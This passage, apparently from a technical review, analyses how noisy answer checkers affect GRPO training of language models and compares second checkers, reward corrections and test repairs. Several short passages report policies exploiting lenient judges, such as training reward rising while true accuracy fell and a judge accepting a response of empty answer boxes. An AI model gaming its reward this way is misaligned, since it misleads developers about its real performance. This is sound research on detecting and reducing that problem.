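Other second checkers have produced gains of a similar size or smaller. Gupta and Joshi report that Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier, which also applies rules first and a model second, added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. They also report that xVerify, a trained answer checker from Chen and colleagues, classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved results by only 0.8 points when used to set rewards. A small gain is plausible where the rule checker wrongly rejects few answers. In Huang and colleagues' sample, Math-Verify accepted 93% of correct mathematics answers.

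### The price in false positives

A second checker improves Youden's index (J) only if it rescues more than it wrongly admits. Suppose the rule checker has a false-negative rate of δ and no false positives. The second checker accepts a share a of the wrongly rejected answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The combined verifier then has a false-negative rate of δ(1 − a) and a false-positive rate of b, so J changes from 1 − δ to

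1 − δ(1 − a) − b = (1 − δ) + δa − b.

A second checker that re-examines rejected answers raises J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, only if δa is greater than b. Here δ is the share of correct answers that the first checker rejects, a is the share of those that the second checker rescues, and b is the share of wrong answers that the second checker accepts. If δ is 10% and a is 80%, b must be below 8%. The limit is stricter on hard problems, where wrong answers greatly outnumber correct ones. For GRPO with groups of eight and a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, b must be below about 4% to strengthen the average update.

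Whether a rounded answer is correct depends on the precision the question requires. Xu and colleagues' list of false negatives includes 85.71 for a reference answer of 600/7, and 1.3% for 1.27%, but both would be wrong if the question asked for an exact value. Because TinyV's training data included numerical approximations, a developer who wants exact answers should test how it treats rounding before using it.

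The model can also learn to produce more of the wrong answers that the second checker accepts. Consulting the second checker only after a rejection does not prevent this, because the rule checker rejects nearly all wrong answers and passes them on. Gupta and Joshi report a case from Huang and colleagues' experiments, in which a fine-tuned language model that wrote out its judgments set the rewards. From about step 450, its rewards diverged from an independent measure of correctness, and true performance declined while the training reward rose. A developer can catch this early by having a stronger judge re-mark a sample of the overturned verdicts throughout training.

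### Adjusting rewards for known error rates

A backward correction works back from the observed reward to an estimate of the true one. The expected observed reward is J·r* + φ, where r* is the true reward and φ the false-positive rate. Cai and colleagues solve this for r* and use the result as the new reward:

r̂ = (r − φ)/(1 − δ − φ).

In the main experiments, δ was 20% and φ was 10%, so J was 0.7. A response that passes gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and one that fails gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. With these values, the average reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, as it should be.

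- A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1.
- A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

The corrected reward is right only on average. When φ is zero, a correct answer gets 1/(1 − δ) if it passes and 0 if it fails. The standard deviation of its corrected reward is √(δ/(1 − δ)), which is 0.5 when δ is 20% and 3 when δ is 90%. The correction makes up for lost reward by increasing the reward for answers that pass, so it becomes unreliable when few correct answers pass.

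The backward correction needs both error rates, and the false-positive rate φ is often hard to estimate. Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false-negative rate δ. It leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies each rollout's ∇ log π by δ if the rollout passed and by δ − 1 if it failed.

With a false-negative rate δ of 20%, accepted answers get a weight of +0.2 and rejected answers get −0.8. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With a false-positive rate φ of 10%, a wrong answer has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, correct answers therefore contribute nothing to the update, and wrong answers become less probable. Because ∇ log π averages to zero over all responses, lowering the probability of wrong answers raises that of correct ones, and the expected update is J times the gradient of the true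 success rate.

The forward weight equals r − (1 − δ), the ordinary reward minus a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient, even if the estimate of δ is poor, but a badly chosen constant makes the update noisier. On a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, with δ at 20% and no false positives, the average squared weight is about eight times what it would be with the prompt's average reward as the constant. The constant 1 − δ suits prompts that the model always solves, because their average reward is 1 − δ.

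### Estimating δ while the model trains

Cai and colleagues estimate δ by sending each rejected answer to TinyV with 10% probability. They multiply the number it overturns by ten to estimate the total false negatives, and assume that every answer the rule checker passed was correct. Suppose 300 of 1,000 rollouts pass, and TinyV re-checks 70 of the 700 rejections and overturns 6. That gives an estimate of 60 false negatives, so δ is about 60/(60 + 300), or 17%. Because the estimate from a single step is noisy, they use a running average that gives the newest estimate a weight of 10%.

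Even a fairly accurate second checker can inflate this estimate by accepting wrong answers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 rollouts are correct and the true δ is 10%. The rule checker then passes 270 rollouts and rejects 730, of which 30 are correct and 700 are wrong. If the second checker accepts all 30 correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones (35), the estimated δ is 65/(65 + 270), or 19%, nearly double the true rate.

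Something similar may have happened in Cai and colleagues' runs. In the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run that combined re-checking with the forward correction, TinyV re-checked 9.3% of all rollouts and overturned 27% of those rejections. If TinyV re-checked a random tenth of the rejections, as it does by default, the rule checker had rejected 93% of rollouts and the estimated δ was about 78%. Huang and colleagues measured a much lower δ, 6% to 14%, for three common rule checkers on problems from the same collection, DeepScaleR.

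Cai and colleagues' checker may have been stricter, since it reads only the last boxed answer and compares numbers and fractions. But TinyV may also have accepted many wrong answers. Xu and colleagues trained it to use a reference answer, while Cai and colleagues mention only the problem and the model's solution as its inputs.

### Why group normalisation cancels the correction

GRPO's reward normalization undoes a backward correction applied beforehand. The correction multiplies the observed reward by 1/J and then subtracts φ/J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the shift, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the multiplier.

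For example, suppose two rollouts in a group of eight pass, with δ at 20% and φ at 10%. Two of the corrected rewards are 1.286 and six are −0.143. Their mean is 0.214 and their standard deviation is 0.619, so each passing rollout has an advantage of (1.286 − 0.214)/0.619 = +1.73. Uncorrected rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantage, so normalization cancels the correction. It also cancels the forward weights when they are used as rewards.

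Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. In the backward version, they subtract the mean corrected reward of the other rollouts in the group and use a fixed or slowly changing scale. In the forward version, they use the weights directly. But subtracting the other rollouts' mean still removes φ, which leaves

(rᵢ − mean reward of the other rollouts)/J,

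or the ordinary difference in rewards multiplied by a constant. Under random errors, the expected update already pointed in the right direction, so the correction only makes it longer. A higher learning rate would do the same.

Dividing the reward by J makes the update larger. When there is a KL penalty, this restores the reward's strength relative to the penalty and can raise the final success rate. Multiplying the penalty's weight by J would have the same effect.

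Neither correction recovers correct answers from a group in which every rollout was marked wrong. The backward version gives all eight rollouts the same corrected reward, so subtracting the mean reduces each one to zero. The forward version gives each rollout a weight of δ − 1, which makes every answer slightly less probable, including any correct ones. No formula that uses only the rewards and the error rates can separate the correct rollouts from the wrong ones, because they all have the same reward.

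The corrections that Cai and colleagues define use a single average rate, δ. A correction could do more if it used a different δ for each answer format. Suppose a checker rejects 45% of correct decimals and 5% of correct fractions. Multiplying the reward by 1/0.55 = 1.82 for decimals and 1/0.95 = 1.05 for fractions would give correct answers in both formats the same average reward. This would remove the average push away from decimals, and because the multipliers differ, group normalisation would not cancel them completely. The correction still couldn't help with a format the checker always rejects, because there would be no reward to multiply.

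### Training runs with corrected updates

Cai and colleagues tested the corrections on small Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled and Llama models and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each run made one pass through problems from DeepScaleR, with groups of eight and a small KL penalty. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers sampled per problem.

Cai and colleagues report that, with injected random errors (δ = 20%, φ = 10%), both corrections performed nearly as well as training on clean rewards and better than uncorrected training. They also tested the corrections with deliberately wrong error rates. The backward correction did worse when the rates were set too high, which makes its divisor too small and its update too large. The forward correction's results barely changed for estimates of δ between 10% and 30%, as expected if δ only sets a constant.

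In another test, the false-negative rate depended on the format of the answer. It was 5% for ordinary formats and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals or answers without a box, and φ was 20% for both. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. (Gupta and Joshi give 20.4% for uncorrected training and 31.2% for the forward correction, which does not match Cai and colleagues' table.)

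These gains are too large for the theory of random errors to explain. With J at 0.75 for ordinary formats and 0.35 for risky ones, uncorrected training should have improved the model slowly, but it made the model worse. Rad and colleagues' Python model still gained several points with J at 0.3. Something else may therefore have gone wrong in the uncorrected run, and the 14-point gain probably overstates what a correction would recover in a more stable run.

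Training on noisy rewards without correction also lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's scores outside mathematics. Its score fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 60.7% to 50.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. With either correction, or with clean rewards, both scores stayed within about a point of their values before this training.

After uncorrected training, the model scored 19.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question has four options, so this is below the 25% or so expected from guessing. The model may have stopped giving answers that the grader could read, in which case the drop doesn't measure lost knowledge. False positives may also have contributed to all of these losses.

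The tests with a real checker are closer to ordinary practice. The table compares five conditions for each model. In the re-check column, TinyV re-checked about a tenth of rejected answers and could overturn those rejections. The last column adds the forward correction.

| Model | Untrained | Rule checker | Language-model judge alone | Rule checker with re-check | Re-check and forward correction |
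|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The combined method beat the rule checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But when Cai and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct, the combined method scored 2.9 and 1.3 points higher than the rule checker on two models, and 0.2 and 0.9 points lower on the other two.

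Re-checking without the correction scored below the plain rule checker for three of the four models. This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' results, because they re-checked every rejection. Re-checking a tenth of rejections can recover at most about a tenth of the false negatives, and it can still add false positives. The judge alone did worse than the rule checker for all four models. In one example, a language-model judge accepted a response that ended in a long string of empty answer boxes.

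These runs don't show that the estimated error rates caused the gains. The corrected runs also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which the uncorrected runs kept. That change alone alters how much each prompt contributes, as it does in Dr. GRPO. A fair comparison would include a run that left out the division but didn't use δ or φ, which Cai and colleagues don't report.

Another test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has the same problem. With injected errors, the combined method scored 33.5% and a stronger checker based on Math-Verify scored 30.7%. Cai and colleagues conclude that the correction adds something that a better checker doesn't provide, but the difference in how the advantages were computed could explain some or all of the gap.

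### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues take a similar approach in noise-corrected GRPO. They model errors as random flips, estimate the probability of each kind, and remove their expected effect from the learning signal. They derive versions for GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Gupta and Joshi explain that this correction also comes after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

Cai and colleagues update their error rate during training, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues estimate theirs from a labelled calibration set. A calibration set gives both error rates and doesn't depend on a second checker's verdicts. But the rates can go out of date as the model changes. They may also be wrong from the start if the incorrect answers in the set differ from the model's own, as the artificial corruptions used for AceMath-7B-RM might.

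Their largest gains came when learned reward models set the rewards, so those gains are weak evidence about rule checkers. Their set-up may also have made noise look more harmful than usual. They trained without clipping, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points. Ordinary clipping might therefore recover some of what the correction recovers.

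### Repairing checkers, answer keys and tests

Of the possible repairs, changes to the rule checker take the least compute. Before comparing answers, a program can clean up whitespace and punctuation, the main cause of failure in one of Xin's configurations. It can also ignore the order of a list when order doesn't matter, or treat "1 and 3" as equal to "1, 3". These rules add almost no running time and few false positives, but they can't catch every correct answer. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the answer is "odd" and the reference is "any odd number of participants", and recognising the match requires reading the question.

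Wrong reference answers need a different fix. A second checker that relies on the reference repeats its errors, and a correction based on average error rates still favours whichever answers pass the check. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhu and Kang's experiments, where the wrong labels came from a model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates, and only re-verifying the labels worked.

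Re-verification has to include solving the problem independently, because comparing responses with the reference answer can't reliably reveal that the reference is wrong. Comparison sometimes reveals this by accident, as when Xu and colleagues' two judging models flagged three questions with wrong reference answers. Problems that never pass after many attempts are a good place to start an audit, because random rejection of correct answers seldom explains a complete lack of passes.

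For code, the simplest safeguard is to run every test on the reference solution. Rajan used this check to filter stricter tests written by a language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the process repaired 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60.

That safeguard misses tests that accept the reference solution but reject other correct ones, such as a test that requires the exact wording of a warning. Finding such tests requires alternative solutions, as in Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym.

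Loosening a test can let incorrect programs pass. Adding the missing requirement to the task description avoids this, because the test stays as strict and the model has a fair chance of meeting it, but the extra information may make the task easier. Either way, most of the work happens before training, whereas a second checker adds work to every step, but an audit fixes only the tasks it covers.

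### Patterns of rejection in the tests

Researchers have tested each remedy on only some patterns of rejection.

| Remedy | Errors in the training experiments |
|---|---|
| Second checker on rejections | Rule checkers' natural rejections in mathematics, which mostly depend on wording, format or notation |
| Backward correction | Injected random errors and format-dependent errors, both with false positives |
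| Forward correction | The same injected errors, a rule checker's natural rejections, and wrong reference answers (where it failed) |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | Injected random flips and the errors of learned reward models |
| Re-verified reference answers | Wrong answers taken from a model's own mistakes |
| Repaired tests | Over-strict tests in software tasks |

The errors Cai and colleagues injected always included false positives, so those runs don't show how much either correction recovers from random false negatives alone. The theory suggests that a higher learning rate would recover almost as much. These experiments also don't cover a math checker that rejects one solution method. TinyV would probably not help there, because it reads only the final answer.

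A developer could also combine these remedies by repairing faulty tasks first, then using a second checker on the answers that are still rejected. Adding these steps one at a time to the same training run would show how much each contributes, and whether the second checker is still worth its false positives once the rule checker and answer keys have improved.
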